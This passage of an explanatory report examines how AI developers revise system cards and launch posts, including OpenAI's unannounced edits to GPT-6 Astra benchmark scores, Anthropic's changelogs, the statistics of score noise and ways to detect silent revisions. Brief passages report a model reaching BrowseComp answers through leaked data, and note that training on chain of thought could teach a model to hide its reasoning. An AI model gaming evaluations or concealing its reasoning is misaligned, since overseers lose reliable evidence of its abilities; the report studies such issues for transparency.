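| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | "Minor updates clarifying" which thresholds require stronger safeguards | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons |
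| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | "A minor revision" | Excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that one of its security standards covers |

By the same test, version 2.1 was also a revision, because a model could cross the new threshold without crossing any earlier one. This time the change added to Anthropic's obligations, so a company that describes a change mildly is not necessarily trying to hide a weakened commitment. Writers of version histories may simply call most updates minor.

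Version 2.2 weakened the ASL-3 Security Standard, a level of protection that the policy requires for more dangerous models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with access to the company's systems who are both highly skilled and working for, or under pressure from, a government. The edit excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so either condition was enough. The standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee stealing a model for personal gain, or an unskilled one blackmailed by a foreign government.

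Calling that change "minor" understates it, but the label probably misled few careful readers. Anthropic dated the entry, gave the old scope next to the new one and referred readers to the policy's changelog for details, so readers could compare the two scopes and disagree with the label.

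## Benchmark scores changed after a launch: GPT-6 Astra

On the afternoon of September 3, 2026, OpenAI changed scores on five benchmarks in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the edits made Astra look better against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and others made it look worse. By September 5, OpenAI had restored most of the original scores. It did not mark these edits on the page, although it explained one score in a footnote.

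The changes became public because a web archive had saved copies of the post throughout the afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared the copies in a *Fortune* article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

### What changed, and when

OpenAI published the post shortly after the planned time of 2 pm Eastern, then withdrew it. The company first told *Fortune* that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. OpenAI's X account linked to the post at 3:32 pm, but many people still got an error message. Forlini could not open the page until nearly 5 pm.

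The archive's first copy dates from 2:23 pm. The hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up) stayed the same through the fifth copy, at 3:11 pm. By the sixth, at 5:20 pm, those rates and the scores on four other benchmarks had changed, so OpenAI made the edits while the page was down or soon after it came back.

| Score | Sept 3, 2:23 pm | Sept 3, about 5:20 pm | Sept 4, evening | Sept 5 |
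|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
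| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | Not given | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | Not given | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | Not given | 56.4% |

The values for September 3 and 4 come from Forlini's article, and those for September 5 come from a stored copy of OpenAI's post. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The ExploitBench row shows scores on OpenAI's own version of that benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Terminal-Bench is a coding benchmark, and HealthBench Professional consists of medical questions.

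The 83% for Fable 5.1 on September 4 is the least certain number in the table. Sol's score, in the next column of OpenAI's table, was also 83%, so Forlini may have read the wrong column. If she didn't, OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's score three times in two days.

OpenAI changed the hallucination and FrontierMath scores again after the post was in general view. These later edits were clearly silent revisions, even where they restored a correct number, because OpenAI gave readers no notice of them. It gave no notice of the first round of edits either, but someone could argue, as with the GPT-4.5 card, that the first text was never properly published, since OpenAI withdrew it within the hour or so before most people could see it.

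One score changed before the launch. In an embargoed draft that OpenAI sent to *Fortune* and other outlets, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions. Forlini gives the live post's figure as 99.99%, but the stored copy has 99.9%, which ARC Prize also reported. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI always verifies its evaluations before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That is reasonable for a draft, and the 98.6% figure had not yet reached the public.

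### How the edits altered the comparisons

Readers use a launch table mainly to compare models, and the edit increased Astra's relative advantage over Sol while slightly reducing the absolute gap. Sol's hallucination rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first copy (12.2% vs. 4.2%) and 4.7 times in the evening copy (9.4% vs. 2%), but the difference fell from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

In the text of the post, OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra is "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. This ratio fits the original pair of scores but not the pair that appeared in the evening. If the sentence was already on the page on September 3, the text was inconsistent with the table until OpenAI restored the old numbers.

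Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath was 9.8 points in the first copy, 19.6 in the evening copy, 14.6 the next day by Forlini's figures, and 9.8 again on September 5. Astra's own score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so anyone who checked only the new model's scores would have missed the changes in its lead.

Other edits reduced Astra's lead. Its score of 39.0% on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench was 7.1 times Sol's original score but only 3.4 times the revised one. On HealthBench Professional, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 fell from 6.8 points to 5.3, assuming Astra's score of 63.4% was the same in the first copy.

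Only two of the edits were still in place on September 5: Astra's 0.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench and the higher HealthBench scores for the two Anthropic models. Together they slightly favoured Anthropic. Forlini's headline, which claimed that OpenAI had boosted Astra's metrics, describes the page on launch evening better than the page two days later. But many reporters and customers read a launch post that first evening, and those who copied the FrontierMath row then would have recorded a lead twice as large as the one OpenAI later settled on.

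### Why a score can move

To produce a benchmark score, a developer picks a checkpoint, decides how long the model may reason and places it in a harness. The developer then runs the model on every test item, grades the answers, averages the grades and copies the result into a table. The number can change at any of these steps. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that most of the settings typically still change in the final days before a launch, and that he was not surprised to see updates.

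OpenAI may have tested a later checkpoint of Astra just before release, which could explain a change in its scores. This explanation is weaker for Sol and Fable 5.1, which were already released. However, OpenAI notes that the Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one in its other products, so a released model's name can cover more than one version.

Reasoning effort almost certainly explains the ARC-AGI-3 change. OpenAI states under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tests a model at several effort settings and reports the best result. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at its best-scoring one, using the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning. The draft has the first number and the live post has the second. OpenAI probably began with the score at maximum effort, then replaced it with the best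 score to follow its own rule.

A similar mix-up could explain the FrontierMath changes. If someone replaced the best scores of Sol and Fable 5.1 with their scores at a single setting, each score would fall or stay the same. Astra had already answered nearly every problem correctly, so its score might not change. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not explained that row.

The harness accounts for the large gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. It also sets limits, such as how many turns a model may take. OpenAI has attributed Sol's low ExploitBench score to such a limit.

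OpenAI's two accounts of that score are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it was looking into going back to 5.5% because the 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy for Sol. In a footnote to the September 5 copy, OpenAI calls the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark" and says that customers using the maximum setting would not face that limit. It adds that Sol reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. In the first account, 11.5% overstates what customers get from Sol, and in the second, 5.5% understates it. OpenAI kept the lower number in the table, which makes the advance from Sol to Astra look larger. The footnote does give both numbers and a cause, which is more than OpenAI provides for any other changed score in the post, but it omits that the table had shown 11.5% for at least a day.

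Grading can also change scores. Developers often use a second model to grade open-ended answers, and it may score the same answer differently on two occasions. If a developer changes the grader or its instructions, the scores of all the models tend to move in the same direction. Both hallucination rates fell, Astra's by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, as they would if the grader had stopped counting certain harmless answers as hallucinations.

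The HealthBench scores of the two Anthropic models also rose together, by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Forlini writes that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards, but OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran the Claude models on this benchmark itself. It used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted the scores for answer length. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Opus 5 as a fallback. Adding the fallback would have changed only Fable 5.1's score, so a correction to the grading or the length adjustment is a more likely explanation for both increases.

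A model may answer the same question differently on a second run even if the developer changes nothing, so rerunning the benchmark could easily produce a change as small as the 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench.

Finally, the changes may have come from a copying error. Forlini describes how different research teams at OpenAI calculate different metrics and send them to a central team for publication, so that team could publish numbers from an outdated file or a shifted column. A copying error would also fit the hallucination rates' return to exactly 4.2% and 12.2%. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers to the decimal, so OpenAI most likely restored results it already had. This doesn't explain where the 2% and 9.4% came from.

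### Why the number of test items matters

Whether chance alone could have moved a score depends on how many items the test contains. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of the random variation in a result. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the difference between two independent runs with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

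√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

If the hallucination benchmark has 500 items, Astra's fall from 4.2% to 2% means 10 hallucinations instead of 21, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The fall of 2.2 points is then about two standard errors, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in twenty. With 2,000 items, the counts would be 84 and 40 and the standard error 0.55 points, so the same fall would be four standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 comparisons.

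| Hypothetical number of items | Astra, 4.2% to 2% | Sol, 12.2% to 9.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 4.0 standard errors | 2.9 standard errors |

Both sizes are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the real one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't include the number of test items. With that number, readers could work out whether a second run was a plausible explanation.

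The formula also overstates how much scores vary by chance if both runs use the same questions, because a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no variation between runs. Chance is therefore a somewhat worse explanation for the hallucination changes than the table suggests.

The FrontierMath percentages in OpenAI's table and in Forlini's account fit a test of 41 problems, apart from a rounding difference of 0.1 points in Sol's score. On that estimate, Astra solved 40 problems, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32, and Sol went from 34 to 33. The edit doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, but the change amounts to four problems, each worth 2.4 points. By the formula, that is 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The 9.8-point drop in mathematics is thus easier to attribute to chance than the 2.2-point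 drop in hallucinations, if the hallucination benchmark has at least 500 items.

OpenAI says its version of ExploitBench contains 20 vulnerabilities. In a single pass, each success would add 5 percentage points, so a score of 5.5% must come from repeated attempts. If OpenAI made the same number of attempts on each vulnerability, it made at least ten on each. With exactly ten, Sol would have succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts in one published version and 23 in the other, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. The turn limit is a better explanation than luck, but the test is small enough that luck may have contributed.

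These calculations weaken OpenAI's general defence. A spokesperson told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. A few points is a small change to a score of 60%, but more than half of a hallucination rate of 4.2%. On a test with 41 problems, random variation alone can exceed a few points. The spokesperson also counted changes of checkpoint or harness as noise, although developers choose both and can report them.

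### Corrections or selective re-running?

OpenAI's spokesperson also said it had "made fixes" so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". Forlini reports that some AI experts wonder whether "benchmaxxing" (re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score) was also involved. She quotes Reuel and Hardy as saying that a company can do this very quickly, and that doing so is better for its marketing.

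Publishing only the best of several runs inflates a score even if every run is conducted properly. If a model averages 60% over many runs of a 100-item test, the standard error of a single run is 4.9 points. A developer that publishes only the best of five runs will report a score of nearly 66% on average. OpenAI's rule of reporting the maximum score at any effort level can cause some of the same inflation, but OpenAI discloses the rule and applies it to its older models too.

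Repeating the hallucination test under the same conditions would probably not have been enough to get 2%. If Astra's true rate was 4.2% and the test had 500 items, fewer than one run in a hundred would come out that low, so OpenAI would have needed either a great many attempts or different conditions. Sol's rate fell at the same time, which also suggests that the conditions changed. But readers may not be able to tell from the scores alone whether a developer chose new conditions because they are more accurate or because they favour its new model.

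The other edits are harder to explain as deliberate selection. A company choosing numbers to promote Astra would have had little reason to double Sol's ExploitBench score or raise Anthropic's HealthBench scores, and it would have had a reason to keep the 2%. Chen's explanation, that settings and results were still changing at launch, accounts for edits in both directions.

The reversals don't clear OpenAI, though. Forlini does not say whether the company restored the hallucination rates before or after she asked about the changes, so it may have acted because a reporter had noticed. OpenAI's defence is also incomplete, because the company has not said which rate was correct. Either 2% was a fix that gave the best estimate, and OpenAI dropped it within about a day, or 4.2% was right all along and the September 3 edit was a mistake.

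The archived copies support a more limited criticism, that OpenAI published scores before it had settled on them and changed them without telling readers. An outsider would need the results for each test item, or a list of all the runs with their dates and settings, to tell a corrected mistake from a choice of more favourable scores. Chen said he would like companies to report what has changed about an assessment when they revise a score.

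People in the industry have reason to be suspicious. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. That dispute was about which model was tested, not about edits to a page after launch, and there is no comparable admission about Astra.

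### Later corrections and conflicting copies

OpenAI was more open about its September 22 correction of Astra's misconfigured HealthBench evaluations, which it recorded in the system card's change log. The entry includes a date and a reason, but not the old or new values. OpenAI also doesn't say there whether the mistake affected the 63.4% HealthBench Professional score in the launch post. If it did, Astra's reported lead over the Anthropic models on that benchmark was wrong both before and after the September 3 edits.

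On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model respects its instructions and limits. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A score can also change because the developer changed the test, in which case both the old and new results may be correct.

The launch post has no such log. Copies of its Japanese and Dutch versions saved on September 10 contain the restored hallucination rates and the ExploitBench footnote, but no notice that any score had changed. OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, a score of 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the Japanese version but 87.8% in the Dutch version, which matches the English copy of September 5. The difference is one problem out of 41. OpenAI may have updated the Japanese page first, or the Japanese score may be a mistake.

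The Dutch table of academic benchmarks looks like an older draft. It compares Astra with Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the English and Japanese versions use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it lists Opus 5 at 93.2% instead of 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also has no score for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a broad test of expert knowledge. In the other two versions, Astra scores 57.2% on that test and its main rival, Fable 5.1, scores 65.0%, so Dutch readers did not see one of the results on which Astra trailed Fable.

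## How labs record changes, and what a full record would contain

When Anthropic revises a system card, it adds a dated changelog near the front. The best entries give the old score, the new score and the cause of the change. OpenAI keeps a log in its card for GPT-6 Astra, but it marked additions to at least two older cards with notes in the text. It also publishes system card "updates" that describe new models and leave the old text unchanged. Researchers have scored how well AI companies disclose changes to their models, but a company can score well and still edit its documents silently.

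### Dates, file names and footnotes

The simplest record is a date at the top of the page, which shows that the page has changed but not how. The date can also be wrong, as it was on OpenAI's o1 page. On its Deployment Safety site, which hosts its system cards, OpenAI dates the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* March 1, 2024. That date is impossible because the card compares both models with o1, which OpenAI released nine months later.

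A developer can also put the date in the file name and keep the old files. Old links then still lead to the version the citing author read, but they don't warn readers that it has since been corrected. OpenAI already does something similar for models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) mentions a dated version of GPT-5, gpt-5-2025-08-07, that programmers can request by name. The GPT-5 system card uses only undated names such as gpt-5-thinking, so readers can't match its safety scores to a dated version.

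Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains two links to the Opus 4.6 card that lead to different addresses. Anthropic probably uploaded that card twice and gave each version its own address. This is better than overwriting the first file, but the file names are strings of 40 letters and digits that don't show which version is newer.

A footnote or a note under a heading has the advantage of appearing next to the changed text. OpenAI used a footnote for the section it added to the o1 card. In the o3 card, OpenAI notes that on April 24, 2026, it added a section about how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. OpenAI gives no reason for the addition. It also doesn't mention the addition at the top of the page, so a reader who skips that section won't know the card has changed. These notes also suit additions better than deletions, which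 leave no text to attach a note to.

In the new section, OpenAI mistakenly writes that it assesses "GPT-5.2 Thinking", a model from December 2025, although the results are for o3. Someone probably copied the paragraph from the later model's card. Without the date, a reader might wonder how the o3 card could mention a model that did not yet exist.

Readers can compare the versions of a report in a repository such as arXiv, which they can't do with only a label or footnote. But they can't tell from the version number how important a change is, since a second version might correct a comma or a risk rating. The repository copy also goes out of date if the developer revises only the copy on its own website.

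### Addenda and "updates"

An addendum keeps existing quotations of the earlier card accurate, but OpenAI uses addenda mainly for new models. Despite its title, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, dated December 11, 2025, introduces GPT-5.2 rather than correcting the August card. OpenAI writes that its approach to safety for the new models is largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and links to both.

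OpenAI's naming adds to the confusion because it uses "addendum", "update" and "system card" for a report that covers a new model but relies on an earlier report for part of its content. OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 document as a "System Card Addendum" but calls it the "GPT-5.1 System Card" on the GPT-5.2 page. It calls the GPT-5.2 document an "Update" in the title and a system card in the link below the title.

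This saves repetition and is reasonable when little has changed between models. But someone who opens only the older card may never learn about the newer one. OpenAI addresses this on the o3 page with a banner that marks the system as no longer in production and links to the current card. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) opens with its publication date, followed directly by the introduction.

In that card, OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-main had become worse at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, and wrote that it would "follow up with a fix". An addendum about GPT-5 would be a good place to report whether the fix worked. Without one, readers have to look through the cards for later models and work out which results apply to GPT-5.

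### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic logs even trivial corrections. The only change logged in the current *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated October 10, corrects the first author's name in a footnote.

The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers three dates and includes a serious correction. On November 24, Anthropic replaced a chart of results on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark in the ARC series. The old chart showed scores on the public test questions, which the model may have trained on. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the training and test questions. The new chart uses a semi-private set of questions that Anthropic did not train on.

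The entry explains what was wrong but gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed them. Anthropic adds that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set. This can't be true of the old chart, which Anthropic says showed public scores.

A long log can obscure an important change, as the entries for December 5 show. Anthropic lists six edits, including a repeated "of" and a wrong figure number in a caption. The fifth adds a paragraph saying that Anthropic has continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. This matters for safety because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Another edit, which Anthropic calls a typo, changes "Claude Opus 4's ability" to "Claude Opus 4.5's ability" in a section about autonomy. The fix is probably right, but it changes which model the sentence describes.

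A developer may also need to revise a card because the product has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public. According to an unofficial web copy of the card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company changed Fable 5 so that requests for help with developing advanced language models go to one of the company's Opus models. The changelog for June 11 lists the new description of this behavior, a deleted word, a deleted footnote and revised references elsewhere.

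The entry doesn't describe the old rule or explain why Anthropic dropped it. Readers can infer that the rule differed in kind from the other safeguards, because Anthropic says it removed the word "further" now that this difference is gone. The deleted footnote was about the alignment of models with the old safeguards, and Anthropic calls it "no longer relevant". That is true for someone deciding whether to use Fable 5 today, but a researcher studying how the model behaved at launch would need it.

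In the same log, Anthropic says it corrected "a minor error" in the description of one figure. It doesn't say what the error was, so readers have to trust that it was minor. Two lines later, it is more specific and says Fable 5 did best on a simulated business task at "high effort", not "max effort".

### The Claude Sonnet 5 entries

A card may have no changelog because it has not been revised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had no changelog at the front when the company released the model on June 30, and neither did Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. Leaving it out is sensible, but readers then cannot tell an unrevised card from a silently revised one. A first entry reading "Version 1, published June 30" would at least let them check whether two copies are supposed to be the same version.

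Anthropic first revised its account of Sonnet 5 on launch day, when it replaced a chart in the launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*. The chart showed cost and performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic replaced the original chart because its method was simpler than the system card's and made Sonnet 5 look worse than it should have. For the new chart, the model could use up to 10 million tokens (small units of text) per task, along with tools and a way to compress its earlier work.

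Schmalbach writes in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the first chart showed Sonnet 5 trailing Opus 4.8, while in the second it appeared able to approach Opus if the user spent enough. His title implies that Anthropic changed the chart because it disliked the result. Anthropic's explanation is more specific, and a chart that contradicts the system card does need correcting. But the company doesn't give the old or new values, and its only description of the text changes is that it "updated the surrounding text".

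Anthropic's log entry about the price was more precise than its entry about the chart, which doesn't give enough detail to reconstruct the old chart. On August 10, Anthropic recorded in the same log that the introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens had become permanent. It also gave the cancelled prices, $3 and $15, and the date they would have taken effect, so a customer can reconstruct the old offer.

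The system card received its own entry on July 10. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), Anthropic added instructions to the BrowseComp section for reproducing the evaluation through its public API. This is useful after a dispute about method because outsiders can now repeat the test. ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences but found no apparent changes to the safety findings, and it attributes many of the differences to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. These claims are uncertain because ConductAtlas also states that both versions are PDFs whose text it cannot compare.

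### A correction with numbers

The most informative entry is in the Sonnet 4.6 card and also concerns BrowseComp. On March 6, 2026, 17 days after the date on the card, Anthropic lowered two scores because a better detection system had found more cases of cheating, in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way, for example by finding it leaked online.

| BrowseComp score | Old | New | Newly flagged answers | Treatment |
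|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked as wrong without a new run |
| Several agents working together | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Run again with the leaks removed, after which 5 were still correct |

The difference in treatment affects the scores. The model could solve nearly half of the flagged problems in the second row without the leak. If the same share held in the first row, a new run would have restored about four of the nine answers and given a score of about 74.3%, so the published 74.01% is probably a little too low. Anthropic also says it rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so scores for other configurations may still include leaked answers.

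With this much detail, readers can check the correction themselves. Nine answers account for 0.71 percentage points, so the test must have about 1,270 problems. In the second row, 5 of the 11 flagged answers were still correct, so losing the other 6 should lower the score by 0.47 points. But it fell by 0.55, or about seven problems. Anthropic may have miscounted, or another answer may have changed during the new run. The discrepancy is trivial, but nobody could have found it if the entry had read "BrowseComp scores updated".

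Both corrections are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.2 points for a score of 74% on that many problems. They are still worth making because cheating can only raise a score, while random variation can raise or lower it.

In the same month, METR published a larger correction, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. "Up to 20%" is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to correct a particular figure. Someone who had quoted a horizon of five hours would know only that the new value was between four and five. If some models' estimates fell more than others, comparisons between models and estimates of the rate of progress would need recalculating too.

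### How the companies compare

All the entries in the next table have a notice and a date, so the differences lie in what else the developer recorded.

| Entry | Says what changed | Gives old and new values or wording | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 card, April 24, 2026 | Yes, a section added | Not needed | No |
| OpenAI, Astra card, September 22, 2026 (HealthBench) | Yes | No | Yes |
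| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 card, November 24, 2025 (ARC-AGI-1) | Yes | For the training data but not the scores | Yes |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 card, March 6, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card, June 11, 2026 (safeguards) | Yes | New rule only | For the deleted footnote but not the new rule |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 launch post, June 30, 2026 | Mostly | No | Yes |

None of the four Anthropic entries links to the earlier text, and neither does OpenAI's note in the o3 card. Anthropic has the better record on the other questions, though the table covers only changes the companies declared.

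Google, Meta and xAI also report changes from one model to the next. Abraham and Bucknall note that Google compares the safety of Gemini 3.1 Pro with that of Gemini 3 Pro in its model card, and that Meta compares Llama 4 with Llama 3.3. In its card for Grok 4.1, xAI explicitly corrects an error in earlier reporting. If xAI made the correction only in that card, readers of the older document will still see the error.

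Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models to programmers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety testing. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. They also scored seven companies that host other developers' models, using four separate questions.

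The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37:

| Company | Points out of 37 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 |
| Anthropic | 20 |
| Google | 18 |
| xAI | 15 |
| Meta | 8 |

Cohere scored 22 but had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because two of the questions did not apply to it. Meta's low score calls for some caution because the company restricted access to its API during parts of the study and the researchers could not check everything directly.

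Eight of the nine companies had a public changelog, but most used it for new models and prices. Only three or four recorded changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both numbers), and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. All nine offered version names that include a date or number, but only two published a full list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

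Seven companies published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. Abraham and Bucknall still gave it only partial credit, because some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal checkpoints. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report.

The study measures whether companies disclose changes to models, but none of its 29 questions covers whether they mark edits to system cards. A company could get full marks for its changelog by announcing every model update, even if it silently rewrote its system cards. The researchers ran into this problem themselves and used Internet Archive snapshots to reconstruct documents that had changed in the year before scoring.

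Other measures also give little or no weight to records of changes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, grades major developers on a broad set of indicators. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after release was one of the weakest areas across companies in its 2025 edition. The scoring system of Mamirov and colleagues gives 1 point out of 100 for a record of how the model's versions have progressed and none for a history of the document's versions.

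### What a full entry would contain

The most developed proposal comes from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who want system cards to be updated after publication and to include a section called "Version history and changelog". In their invented example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the flaw an identification number, strengthens the safeguards and publishes version 1.3 of the card. The changelog entry includes the date, the type of change, the flaw's number, a summary, the affected sections and a link to an incident report.

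The hazard number is useful because it would let readers follow one problem through several cards. The list of affected sections would have helped readers of the o1 card, where OpenAI left a statement about the tested model that conflicted with the card's new section. But the sample has weaknesses. It classes the medical flaw as a "minor" change, and the incident report is an internal link that outsiders presumably can't open. The version history skips from 1.0 to 1.2. The sample also has no field for old and new values, because it is meant mainly to record changes to the product.

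In the Astra case, Chen asked for an explanation of the revised scores. Such an explanation would cover the cause, but readers also need to know which of the card's claims still hold. The entry below adds that information to the invented card from the first section, in which the developer lowered a score for refusing harmful requests from 91% to 87%.

| Field | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 1.2, March 9. Replaces version 1.1 of February 20. |
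| Place | Section 3.2 and the summary. We corrected the launch post on the same day. |
| Old value | 91% (910 of 1,000 harmful requests refused) |
| New value | 87% (870 of 1,000) |
| Checkpoint | The released model, for both values |
| Harness | Unchanged: one request at a time, no tools, default instructions |
| Cause | The automatic grader counted 40 answers as refusals because they began with a warning. The model then gave the harmful information. We regraded the stored answers and did not run the model again. |
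| Other scores affected | The same error raised the previous model's score, which falls from 87% to 86%. |
| Effect on conclusions | We withdraw the claim that the new model refuses more reliably than the previous one. The overall risk rating did not depend on this test. |
| Earlier copy | Version 1.1 remains available, with a link to this entry. |

The checkpoint and harness are worth stating even when they haven't changed, so readers can rule them out as causes. The field for other scores prevents the developer from fixing its new model's score while leaving the same error in the comparison.

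The effect on conclusions is the hardest field to fill in and often the most important. In this example, the new model's score falls by only four points, but its lead over the previous model shrinks from four points to one. With 1,000 requests, the original lead is nearly three standard errors and the corrected lead is less than one. The correction removes the evidence for an improvement, and a reader who saw only the new model's two scores would miss this.

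### Costs and hazardous text

Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect that engineers may see the extra work of writing these entries as an obstacle to releasing products quickly. They propose that software generate the card and its history each time the developer builds a new version of the system. Mamirov and colleagues also want developers to publish documentation in machine-readable form. Automation would help record dates, version numbers and changed values, but it is less likely to identify the cause of a change correctly or detect that a sentence in the summary no longer follows from the table.

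A strict rule could also delay corrections. Anthropic replaced its Sonnet 5 chart on launch day. If it had needed to write a complete entry first, the wrong chart would have stayed up longer. A developer could avoid this delay by correcting the text at once with a short notice, then adding the cause when it knows it. It should state in the notice that the explanation is unfinished, so that readers don't assume the edit was routine.

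A careful developer that logs every error will seem to make more mistakes than one that edits silently, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that readers may treat documented risks as evidence of negligence. A log can also become too long to be useful, as the December entries for Opus 4.5 suggest. Grouping spelling and formatting fixes at the end would solve most of that problem.

Keeping earlier copies is harder to defend when the old text is dangerous. A card might include a working jailbreak or too much detail about a weapons test, and the developer would have good reason to remove that material from public view. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing the test methods and broad hazards but sharing the exact prompts, filter settings and ways around safeguards only with trusted parties. The same approach would work for deletions. A public entry could give the date, the kind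 of material and the reason, while an outside evaluator keeps the full earlier copy.

The developer could also publish a hash of the withheld file, a short string computed from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so an auditor who later received the file could confirm that it was the original. ConductAtlas already publishes hashes for the two copies of the Sonnet 5 card it saved.

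This arrangement has two risks. If a web archive still has the old page, a precise notice may lead attackers to the passage, so the developer may need to leave out the exact location until the archive removes its copy. A company could also call a finding hazardous when it is merely embarrassing, so the outside evaluator should confirm the reason for the deletion as well as store the file.

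## How outsiders find out that a document has changed

Outsiders detect a silent revision by comparing the current text with a copy someone saved earlier. Software can do this every day, but it reports many changes that don't matter and misses some that do. Between July 21 and September 10, 2026, ConductAtlas reported at least twelve changes to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 system card. At least eleven involved only the page's title, its links to other articles or similar details. There is no known count of how often developers revise their cards.

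### From a saved copy to a finding

Checking a document for changes takes seven steps:

1. Save a copy of the file or page, with its address and the time.
2. Compute the copy's hash.
3. Fetch the document again later from the same address.
4. Compute the new copy's hash and compare the two. If they match, the files are identical and the check is over.
5. If they differ, extract the text from both copies.
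6. Run a diff, a comparison that lists what someone added, removed or altered.
7. Read the differences and decide whether any of them changes the substance.

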